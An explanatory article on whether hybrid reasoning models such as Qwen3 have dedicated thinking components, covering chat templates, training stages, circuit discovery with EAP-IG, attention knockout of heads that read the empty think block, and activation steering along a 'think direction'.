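# Do hybrid reasoning models have dedicated thinking components, and what compensates when thinking is off?

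## How one model thinks or answers directly, and how its components are tested

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can answer a question in two ways using the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In thinking mode, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In non-thinking mode, it starts its answer immediately. A few characters in the prompt, or a setting in the software that builds the prompt, selects the mode.

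Developers used to offer separate models for reasoning and for answering directly. The Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud, for instance, offered QwQ for reasoning and Qwen2.5 for chat before combining the two functions in the Qwen3 family in April 2025. A combined model saves the cost of running two, and users can pay for long reasoning only when a problem needs it.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the same weights, it solved 74% of them in thinking mode and about 17% in non-thinking mode. The gap may arise because some parts of the network are used only in thinking mode, or because the same parts are used in both modes but have more text to work on when the model thinks. Nearly all the direct evidence on this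 comes from the smaller Qwen3 models, so the findings may not apply to larger models or other model families.

### What the prompt contains in each mode

A language model reads one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into that string and marks where each turn begins and ends.

Suppose a user asks for the product of 17 and 24. With thinking on, the Qwen3 template places the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, then ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes an opening think tag, its reasoning, a closing think tag and the answer. The text between the two tags is the think block.

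The prompt is the same with thinking on or off up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With thinking off, the template then adds an opening think tag, a blank line, a closing think tag and another blank line. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows the line of code that does this, which runs only when the setting `enable_thinking` is false. The model therefore starts writing after an empty think block. In its training data an answer always follows a closed think block, so it writes an answer. Zhu and colleagues count four tokens in the empty block, and these are the only difference between the two prompts.

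Users can also type "/think" or "/no_think" in a message, and the model follows the most recent command, but only as reliably as it has learned to. The empty think block is more reliable. Qwen says this setting strictly prevents thinking content, and Zhu and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-8B never wrote a closing think tag of its own in 1,260 non-thinking responses.

With an empty think block, the model can still work through a problem in its visible answer. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,700 tokens per response in non-thinking mode, which leaves plenty of room for step-by-step calculation. The three small Qwen3 models averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens in thinking mode. They also used words and phrases of reflection, such as "wait" and "hmm", 120 to 130 times per response in that mode, compared with about 1.3 times for Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode.

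### How training puts both modes into one model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training that the Qwen team used for its largest models after pre-training on general text. The first two stages produced a pure reasoning model. The team first fine-tuned the model on a modest number of worked examples of long reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, using GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Over 170 steps of reinforcement learning, the score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 on the 2024 AIME.

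The team added direct answering in the third stage, which it calls thinking mode fusion, by fine-tuning the model further on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. To get the thinking examples, the team had the stage-two model answer the stage-one questions again and kept the acceptable responses, so that the new training would not weaken the model's existing reasoning. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks, and each had an empty think block before the answer. Both kinds of example therefore have the same format and differ only in the contents of the block. A final stage of reinforcement learning, over more than 20 kinds of task, rewarded the model for obeying the mode flags, among other things.

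In the large models, then, direct answering was added later, to a network that already reasoned at length. This is the reverse of the order implied by picturing thinking mode as an extra module added to a chat model.

As a side effect of fusion, the model can answer from incomplete reasoning, though the Qwen team reports that it never trained the model to do this. When a user sets a limit on thinking, the software can stop the model partway through its reasoning, insert a sentence saying that time is short, and close the think block so that the model answers. Apparently the process that writes the answer can work from a full, partial or empty think block.

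For the smaller models (the five dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights and the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B), the team instead taught the two modes by distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. The student first trained on teacher responses in both modes. It then generated responses in one mode or the other, and the team adjusted its weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The team found that distillation took less computation than reinforcement learning and worked better for small models.

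Most of the internal studies use Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, which are distilled models that learned both modes together by imitation. Qwen3-32B learned to reason before it learned to answer directly, and that difference alone could give it a different internal organization.

Some hybrid models choose the mode themselves. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights that first trained on 1.7 million examples, some with reasoning and some with direct answers. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model answered each question in both modes and received a reward for the mode that scored better. Such a model has to compute the choice of mode from the question. In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, the template sets the mode before the model produces any tokens, so the network only has to detect it.

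### Hybrid models in late 2026

Several developers besides Qwen use this design. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) cites hybrid models from DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the Kimi team, and reports experiments on MiniCPM4.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. It also notes that proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort, which gives finer control than an on-off switch.

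Within months, Qwen itself replaced three of its hybrids, the 4B, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B models, with pairs of separate checkpoints (saved sets of weights), released between 21 July and 6 August 2025. The Instruct-2507 models support only non-thinking mode and write no think blocks. The Thinking-2507 models support only thinking mode, and their template supplies the opening think tag so that they cannot skip it. Qwen gave no reason for the split in its release notes. Later that year, it also released separate Instruct and Thinking versions of its vision-language models.

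Separate checkpoints came with much better direct answers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 19.1 on the 2025 AIME for the original Qwen3-4B, which has both modes in one set of weights, with thinking off, and 47.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Because the newer model is also a later, improved version, the comparison cannot separate the effect of splitting the modes from the effect of better training.

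The 2507 releases did not include the 1.7B and 8B models, which remain hybrids. Researchers still use them, along with the original 4B, to study how the modes differ internally.

### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, uses the example of a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

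At every token of that sentence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The vector at the final word "in" at first represents little more than that word. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The layers must therefore add information that favours "Paris" to the vector at "in".

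Attention heads and feed-forward layers do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one by giving each earlier token a weight and adding a weighted mixture of their information. A head at "in" that puts most of its weight on "Tower" brings over information about the tower. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each token position separately. It can, for instance, add facts about the building to the vector at "Tower". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found roughly this division of roles. Early feed-forward layers add a subject's attributes to its vector, and attention layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

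Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward layer, for a total of 1,152 heads. Qwen3-1.7B has 448 heads. The label L18H19 means head 19 of layer 18.

In this architecture, information moves between token positions only through attention. The four tokens of the empty think block can therefore affect the later text of an answer only through heads that attend to them, either directly or through tokens in between. The architecture does not determine how many heads attend to these tokens or what the rest of the network does with the information.

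Researchers often use the term "circuit" for the parts of a model that produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with "Paris". Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, treat every attention head and feed-forward layer as a node in a graph and connect each node to the later ones that receive its output. A circuit is the subset of nodes and connections that researchers identify as responsible for the behaviour.

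### Ablation, activation patching and attention knockout

Watching which components are active shows only a correlation with the output. To learn what the output depends on, researchers change something inside the network while it runs.

**Ablation** removes a component's output. An experimenter might set one head's output to zero while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and check whether "Paris" becomes less likely. If it does, the model needed that head. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also lists averages, random values and values from a different input as replacements. The choice matters because the later layers may never have received a zero there in training, and they may fail for that reason rather than because the head's information is missing. Ablation can also make a head that normally supplies "Paris" look unimportant, if another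 head carries the same information.

**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run with activations from another. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the *PatchLens* example, the model first reads the Eiffel Tower sentence, and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then reads "The Colosseum is in" and produces "Rome". In a third run, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference. A full experiment repeats the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of sentences. The two runs can also come from two models, such as one before and one after further training.

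Patching between modes is harder than patching between the sentences about the two landmarks. Those sentences line up almost word for word, but a model soon writes different text in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, and different text alone produces different activations. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model read the same fixed response after each of the two prompts.

**Attention knockout** leaves the heads in place but blocks attention between chosen tokens. The experimenter sets the attention from "in" to "Eiffel Tower" to zero in some or all heads, which then spread their attention over the remaining tokens. If the probability of "Paris" falls, information was passing through the blocked connection. Blocking only one layer can miss information that already moved in an earlier layer, as the 2023 study of factual recall notes. Blocking every layer prevents this,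 but information may still pass through an intermediate token.

All three methods require an experimenter to read and overwrite a model's activations, the numbers it produces in the middle of a computation. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so outside researchers work on models whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen3 models are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the small ones run on modest hardware. Park and colleagues say they chose Qwen3-8B partly because its template turns thinking on or off explicitly, which makes for a clean comparison. They contrast it with systems that route a question to either a fast model or a deeper one. In those systems, the two behaviours can sit in two different networks, so comparing components would not show how one set of weights supports both.

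### Three meanings of "dedicated"

Whether thinking mode has dedicated components depends on what "dedicated" means. Researchers use the word, or similar ones, for at least three different properties, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| Used only in thinking mode | The component contributes to the output in thinking mode and does not in non-thinking mode |
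| Needed only in thinking mode | Removing the component harms performance in thinking mode and leaves non-thinking mode intact |
| Used to select the mode | Changing the component's activity moves the model towards the other mode while the prompt stays the same |

A component can be active in a mode without being needed there. For example, a head that compares the current line of working with an earlier one might be active in both modes but matter only in a think block thousands of tokens long, where an early slip would otherwise ruin the result. Another head might be active only inside think blocks and make the word "wait" more likely, but the model would reach the same final answer without it, so the head would matter only for style.

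Components that select the mode may do no reasoning themselves. In Qwen3, they may even act in non-thinking mode, since only non-thinking prompts contain the empty think block. A head that attends to this block would keep the model in non-thinking mode, so removing the head should produce more thinking. Zhu and colleagues report a small group of heads that behave this way. It remains open whether any other part of the network is used only in thinking mode.

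Park and colleagues conclude that hybrid models have no dedicated thinking heads, based on a comparison of the circuits found in each mode. Whether or not it finds dedicated heads, such a comparison gives evidence about which components each mode uses, not which ones thinking mode needs. To find out which ones it needs, researchers have to remove shared heads and measure the damage in both modes.

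## The view that thinking mode has no components of its own

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and revised in 2026) is mostly about what training does to a model's attention heads, but one part compares Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Park and colleagues found no heads that appeared only with thinking on, and many that appeared only with thinking off. They think thinking mode uses a small, well-chosen part of a pool of heads available in both modes, and that turning thinking off brings in a larger, less efficient part.

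A head "appears" in a mode if it belongs to the circuit for that mode, so the result depends on how the researchers find circuits. They use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

### How the method scores a connection

The nodes in the graph that EAP-IG uses are the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, plus the input and the output. Qwen3-8B has 1,190 of them. Each node has a connection, or edge, to every node downstream of it, so the number of edges grows quickly as nodes are added. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, has 32,491 edges. Counted the same way, Qwen3-8B has between one and two million, depending on how one treats inputs that several heads share.

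To find out which edges matter for a task, the experimenter needs pairs of prompts. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a model choosing a verb. The clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", by "is". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one edge the activation it would have carried with the corrupted prompt. If "are" becomes much less likely, that edge matters for verb agreement.

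This is activation patching applied to a single edge. Patching every edge would require a separate run for each, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for a model with a million or more edges. An earlier technique, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. For each edge, EAP multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient on the clean prompt. The whole calculation needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

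The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only very small changes. If the model already gives "are" a probability of 99%, slightly changing one edge may have no visible effect, and the gradient will be close to zero. Replacing the edge's activation completely might still make the model write "is". The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP's scores with the results of real patching and found a weak correlation (R² of 0.27), with EAP overestimating the effects by about a factor of two.

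EAP-IG reduces the problem of flat gradients by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, then taking the average. The score of an edge from node *u* to node *v* is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

where:

- $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt.
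- $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts as token embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens before the first layer. Words cannot be blended, but these vectors can.
- $m$ is the number of steps between the two prompts, and $k$ counts them. The blend moves towards the clean prompt as $k$ rises and reaches it when $k = m$.
- $L$ is a measure of how far the model's output has moved, and the fraction beginning with $\partial$ is its gradient with respect to the input of *v*.

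Suppose *u* outputs a single number, 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradients at three successive steps are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the edge scores (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. EAP would use only the gradient on the clean prompt, which is 0, so it would score the edge 0.

For $L$, Park and colleagues use a general measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the model's next-token probability distribution after a change differs from its normal one. KL divergence suits a comparison of reasoning modes because it doesn't require a single correct next word, as a test of choosing between "is" and "are" does. Plain EAP cannot use it because the two distributions are identical on an unaltered clean prompt, so both the divergence and its gradient are zero. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, KL divergence is also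 a common way of judging a finished circuit, so the scores are based on the same quantity as the later test.

EAP-IG has done well in comparisons with other methods. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that the best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, and methods that learn which components to mask. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts a version of EAP-IG among the benchmark's two best attribution methods, though RelP, a newer technique tested in the same paper, scored highest on three of five tasks.

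### From scores to a circuit

After scoring every edge, Park and colleagues keep the top 5,000, which for Qwen3-8B is at most about 0.5% of the total. They then simplify the circuit with a threshold of 0.1, which leaves only the more important edges, and remove any node left without an edge. A head therefore belongs to a circuit if at least one of its edges scores highly enough.

Circuits can become very small at this point. The same group used a similar procedure in *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of how models recall facts that change over time. They report that their circuits in Llama 2, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, averaged 42 nodes and 87 edges for facts tied to a date, and 54 nodes and 110 edges for facts that stay the same.

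The last step is to check that the circuit is faithful, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. In the verb example, the circuit still receives information about several keys, while the rest of the network receives information about only one. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is enough to produce the right verb.

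Hanna and colleagues turn this into a number. Let $b$ be the full model's performance on clean prompts, $b'$ its performance on corrupted prompts, and $m$ the circuit's performance (a different $m$ from the number of steps above). Faithfulness is then

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with everything corrupted. They looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Park and colleagues describe the same kind of check in their method but report no faithfulness score for either mode of Qwen3-8B.

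### The two modes of Qwen3-8B

To compare the modes, Park and colleagues built circuits from AIME problems. For the prompts, they sampled the model's own responses and inserted them into the chat template. Their samples for reasoning models include think blocks that begin "Okay, so I have this problem" or "Alright, so I have this geometry problem here", and one empty think block.

They report their main result in the caption to their table of ablation scores: they found no further reasoning heads in thinking mode, so they removed heads only with thinking off. In the non-thinking circuit, they found what they call "enormous attention heads", meaning an enormous number of them.

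The paper gives no head counts for Qwen3-8B in either mode, and no figure for the overlap between the two circuits. The published evidence is a diagram of one example circuit per mode, with an accompanying description. Taken literally, though, the claim that no head is exclusive to thinking mode means that every head in the thinking circuit also belongs to the non-thinking circuit. It is unknown how many other heads the non-thinking circuit contains.

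The diagrams also show that, with thinking on, the circuit has fewer heads but denser connections among certain nodes. Park and colleagues associate this density with high-level mathematical reasoning that the model has internalized, and they see a similar pattern in a smaller model after GRPO. They therefore find the connections between heads distinctive in thinking mode, but deny that the mode has heads of its own.

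Failing to find components specific to thinking mode is informative only if the method could have detected them, and the earlier study of dated facts gives some reason to think it could. Park, Yoon and colleagues compared Llama 2's circuits for facts such as who was president of South Korea in a given year with its circuits for facts that do not change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. Two heads, L15H0 and L18H3, appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none of the circuits for unchanging facts. Setting the output of these heads to zero confirmed their role, lowering the average probability of the correct answer from 29.7% to 25.6% on dated facts but only from 61.8% to 61.7% on unchanging ones.

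This reassurance applies less to Qwen3 than to Llama 2. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) repeated the search on newer models, after adapting the software to their attention design, in which several heads share some of their inputs. The search found three such heads in Google's Gemma 2 2B but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. Either those two models handle dates without specialised heads, or the method is worse at finding such heads in them.

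### A common pool of heads

Park and colleagues describe the switch between modes as a "selective gate". With thinking on, the gate lets through only the heads relevant to the task. With thinking off, the model loses its most effective way of solving hard problems and partly makes up for this by using a wider variety of heads. They call the extra heads compensatory.

One possible explanation is that a think block divides the work into small steps. In the AIME problem where Aya walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop, a model that has already written an equation for each walk only needs to subtract one from the other, and a few heads may be enough to copy the right terms. A model that has written nothing yet has to represent much more of the problem at once, and several heads may contribute overlapping or partly irrelevant information. The extra heads would then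 reflect a harder computation at each token. This is a conjecture, because the circuit comparison identifies which heads have important connections but not what they compute.

The best additional evidence for the gate comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has no non-thinking mode and learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Park and colleagues built one circuit for it in the usual way and another from an answer it produced without an explicit opening think tag. The second circuit was more complex and had many more heads, and they compare it to the non-thinking circuit of Qwen3-8B. If the comparison holds, the missing think block explains the additional heads, whether or not a model has learned a separate mode for answering directly. But this evidence again comes from example diagrams without counts, so it supports the idea without establishing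 it.

The circuits alone do not show that the extra heads are "compensatory." The study of dated facts treated heads found under only one condition as specialists in that condition. By the same reasoning, the extra heads in Qwen3-8B could be specialists in answering directly. Park and colleagues interpret them differently because disabling some of them raised several of the model's non-thinking scores, although the intact model kept a slight advantage when it could make many attempts at each problem. They infer that the extra heads add noise to a single answer but help the model explore different solutions. They did not disable any of the heads that both modes share, so their results do not show how much thinking mode needs the heads in its own circuit.

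### The contrast with models trained only to reason

The absence of thinking heads in Qwen3-8B is surprising because the rest of *Thinking Sparks!* reports that training for reasoning adds heads to a model's circuits, and one might expect a hybrid model to keep those heads for thinking mode. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had 32 heads in its AIME circuits that were missing from those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ordinary mathematics model used for comparison. About two-thirds of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's heads and all of its feed-forward layers remained in use.

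The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Park and colleagues compare the distilled model's weights before and after reasoning training, but for Qwen3-8B they compare two prompts given to the same weights. Training may well have created reasoning heads in Qwen3-8B, but if the model uses them in both modes, comparing the modes cannot reveal them. To find them, the researchers would have to compare Qwen3-8B with its base model, which had not yet learned either mode, and they did not include that model.

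The contrast matters to the argument because a model trained only to reason shows what new reasoning machinery looks like in a circuit, while the hybrid model shows that switching modes does not turn such machinery on and off. On this view, a hybrid model resembles a single reasoning model that receives either a helpful or an unhelpful start, and most of the difference in performance comes from how well it can use heads that are available in both modes.

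Qwen3-8B's training makes this view plausible. Its distillation did not reserve any attention heads for one mode, and a head that copies a number from the question to the current line of working is useful in both. But heads could still have specialised during distillation, so settling the matter requires evidence from inside the network.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few model families. They compared thinking and non-thinking modes only in Qwen3-8B. Their work on training also covers some Llama models, but those can't switch between thinking and answering directly.

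Proponents of this view also recognise that a single head can serve several functions. For example, a head in both circuits might copy numbers during direct answers and, within a think block, also find an earlier line that needs checking. This head would count as shared, even though it performs the second function only in thinking mode. "No dedicated heads" therefore means that no whole head is exclusive to thinking mode, though a shared head may still have functions that are.

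The remaining limit is that a circuit depends on the prompts used to build it, so different problems, or a different part of the same response, could produce a different set of heads. This complicates comparing modes because the prompt also sets the mode. Some of the extra heads may be in the non-thinking circuit only because they attend to the empty think block, regardless of what they contribute to the mathematics.

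## The view that a few components switch modes and the rest are shared

If some heads belong to Qwen3-8B's non-thinking circuit only because they attend to the empty think block, directly measuring attention to the block should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues did this in October 2026 for Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. They found a small set of heads that pass on most of the block's influence over later text, and they argue that these heads keep the model in non-thinking mode.

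On this view, the components for reasoning at length are available in both modes, and a few other components determine whether the model uses them. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' claim that thinking mode has no reasoning heads of its own, but it adds a mechanism, a group of heads that detect the closed block.

Zhu and colleagues arrived at these heads while investigating a question about training. Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a hybrid model in non-thinking mode to get better answers without generating a think block. The answers do improve, but this may only be because the model is moving back towards its thinking mode, an effect that Zhu and colleagues call thinking leakage. To test for it, they needed to measure how close a model is to thinking mode internally.

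### The think direction

They had the original model read its own non-thinking answers to the 90 AIME problems twice, once after the thinking prompt and once after the non-thinking prompt. Both times, they recorded the residual stream at the middle layer (layer 18 of 36 in the 8B and 4B models, layer 14 of 28 in the 1.7B). In the thinking run, an opening think tag came just before each answer, so the model processed the answer as if it were inside a think block.

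Averaging the residual stream over all the tokens gives one vector per mode, and the think direction $v$ is the difference between them:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{original, thinking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original, non-thinking}}$$

Because the words are identical in both runs, $v$ reflects only the model's response to the prompt.

The same text also serves to measure any later change to the model. The changed model reads it after the non-thinking prompt, and the shift $\delta$ is the difference from the original model in the same mode. The coordinate of the shift along the think direction is

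$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{changed, non-thinking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original, non-thinking}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) in non-thinking mode and (5, 5) in thinking mode. The think direction $v$ is (4, 3), and its squared length is 25. If training moves the non-thinking average to (4.5, 1.5), the shift is (3.5, −0.5), and α is (3.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3) / 25 = 0.5. Training has moved the average halfway to thinking mode along $v$, and also by (1.5, −2) at a right angle to $v$, which α does not measure.

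An α of 0 therefore means no movement towards thinking mode, and an α of 1 means movement as large as the difference between the modes. α measures the model's internal state while it reads, so a high value does not guarantee that the model would reason at length when writing. Researchers also disagree about whether the direction represents reasoning or only a style of writing.

### The heads that read the empty think block

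Zhu and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention goes to the four tokens of the empty block, averaged over response positions. About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention. Only seven heads in the 8B and 4B models, and five in the 1.7B, give it 10% or more. In Qwen3-8B, the three highest are L4H23 at 64%, L18H19 at 25% and L12H4 at 18%.

A head can attend strongly to a token and still copy nothing important from it. To find out what depends on this attention, Zhu and colleagues used attention knockout. They left the prompt as it was but blocked attention from the response to the four tokens, in some or all heads. They then measured α and a second quantity, which shows how far the model's next-token predictions move towards those of thinking mode:

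$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(p_T \parallel p_X)}{\text{KL}(p_T \parallel p_N)}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_N$ are the original model's predictions in thinking and non-thinking mode, and $p_X$ are its predictions in non-thinking mode after the knockout. If the divergence from thinking mode is 0.025 before the knockout and 0.007 after it, R is 72%. Each cell in the table gives α and then R.

| Change to the original model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
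|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the empty block from the prompt | 1.03, 93% | 1.11, 88% | 1.08, 92% |
| Cut all heads off from the block | 1.11, 89% | 1.17, 85% | 1.13, 90% |
| Cut off the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78, 72% | 0.88, 74% | 0.66, 77% |
| Cut off a random 5% of heads | 0.03, 3% | 0.04, 6% | 0.02, 3% |
| Cut off the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59, 53% | 0.56, 42% | 0.11, 25% |
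| Cut off a random 1% of heads | 0.00, 0% | 0.00, 1% | 0.00, 0% |

The random figures are averages over five draws. Even the most effective random draw of 5% of heads in Qwen3-8B gave an α of only 0.14. The comparison is also fair because Zhu and colleagues chose the block-reading heads by their attention alone, before seeing the knockout's effect.

The "few components" that carry the mode signal are a few dozen heads of unequal importance, and the remaining heads still account for part of the signal. Five percent of the heads is 58 heads in the two larger models and 22 in the smallest. The top 1% has a large effect in Qwen3-8B, where it is about a dozen heads, but moves α by just 0.11 in Qwen3-1.7B, where it is four or five. Some of the top heads may also belong to Park and colleagues' non-thinking circuit, but the one published diagram of that circuit is not enough to check.

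When the block is deleted, the response directly follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, with no opening think tag. The model's activations still move all the way to those of thinking mode, so the opening tag seems unnecessary for the thinking state. The network computes something close to that state unless a closed block precedes the text, which suggests that thinking is the default and that the block-reading heads suppress it.

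### No knockout during free generation

In these experiments, the model processed the first 2,048 tokens of recorded answers and generated no text. Zhu and colleagues report no knockout during free generation, so it is unknown whether cutting those 58 heads off from the block while Qwen3-8B was answering would make it write a long chain of reasoning or solve more AIME problems.

Zhu and colleagues also left the first token of the response out of R, because the model predicts it at the last token of the empty block and the knockout affects only later positions. The two modes differ most at this first token, where the divergence between their predictions is 17 to 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Over the following tokens, the divergence averages only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token, because the two modes mostly predict the same next word when given the same answer so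 far. The 72% is therefore a share of these small per-token differences, though over 2,000 tokens they add up to more than the difference at the first token.

During free generation, a response that opens like a finished solution may continue like one, even if heads no longer attend to the block. The knockout would then have a smaller effect than the one in the table. It could also have a larger one, since each reflective word the model writes would make further reflection more likely.

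*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) independently examined where Qwen3-4B's heads attend when the model produces the first token of its response, using harmful requests rather than mathematics problems. In non-thinking mode, many heads attended to the area of the think tags. This need not conflict with the finding that only a handful of heads attend strongly to the block, because the two measurements cover different positions. The block sits immediately before the first token, and many heads may attend to it there simply because it is close. An average over a whole response picks out the heads that still attend to it hundreds of tokens later.

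### Steering a model that is writing

Free generation provides better evidence for the think direction than for the heads. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer the AIME problems with the non-thinking prompt while they added a multiple of a think direction to its residual stream at layer 18 for every token it generated. They estimated this direction from the model's own responses in the two modes, rather than from a single fixed text.

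Zhu and colleagues kept the empty think block in the prompt throughout. Without steering, the model solved 19% of the problems and averaged about 2,800 tokens and 1.9 reflection words per response. It solved 29% when they added the direction at half strength and 60% at full strength. At full strength, its responses averaged 15,800 tokens and 81 reflection words, and about a quarter of them reached the 32,768-token limit. These figures come from one response per problem, and the paper gives no result for steering with an unrelated direction.

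Liu and Honavar supply such a control and a second model family. They steered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B at layer 20 on 120 competition problems, adding up to twice the average difference in activations between the modes. At its best setting, each model recovered roughly 70% of the gap between its non-thinking and thinking accuracy. For the control, they built a reference direction from the clean solution a model writes after thinking. Steering along that direction produced no comparable gain, so the effect depends on the direction in which the activations are pushed.

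These results meet the test for one of the three meanings of "dedicated", selecting the mode, because changing the activity moves the model towards thinking while the prompt stays the same. But the researchers changed a direction in the residual stream, to which many heads and feed-forward layers contribute. The test has succeeded for the block-reading heads themselves only on recorded text.

### What reinforcement learning does in non-thinking mode

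Zhu and colleagues then trained all three models with GRPO in non-thinking mode on a public set of mathematics problems. At each step, the model answered 256 questions five times each. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it did not favour long answers or words of reflection.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 17% to 43% over 67 steps, still well below the 74% it reaches in thinking mode. Its answers also came to resemble its thinking, and the same happened with the smaller models.

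| Non-thinking mode, before and after training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,700 to 7,200 | 3,000 to 6,300 | 2,500 to 4,700 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 to 13.0 | 2.1 to 9.5 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% to 94% | 50% to 86% | 50% to 84% |
| α | 0 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.21 |

The original model, kept fixed, scores each response by how much more probable it is after the thinking prompt than after the non-thinking prompt. The think win rate is how often a response from the trained model scores higher than one of the original model's non-thinking responses, so it starts at 50% by definition. Text from the original model's think blocks has a win rate of 100%.

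Training also shifted the 8B model at a right angle to the think direction $v$, by 0.58 times the length of $v$. This was about as large as its shift along $v$, so some of what the model learned may have nothing to do with thinking mode.

Liu and Honavar measured how far the average activation in each mode moved during GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, as a fraction of the original distance between the modes. At the two checkpoints they examined, the non-thinking average had moved by 53% and then 66% of that distance, while the thinking average had moved by only 6% and 10%. The modes therefore grew closer mainly because non-thinking mode moved toward thinking mode.

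Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers has this effect because of how GRPO weights them. A correct answer counts for more when the other answers to the same question are wrong. A single correct answer among five receives a weight of +1.79, but if four are correct, each receives +0.45. The rare correct answers to hard questions therefore have the most influence, and these tended to be more like thinking. Within a group of five, the correct answers also had higher think win rates than the wrong ones, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

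These differences are small, but they are all in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues calculated a single gradient step from 2,990 answers by the original 8B model, and it raised α by 0.0075. When they shuffled the weights among the five answers in each group, α fell by 0.0022. The increase in α therefore depends on which answers the training rewards, not just on training on the model's own text.

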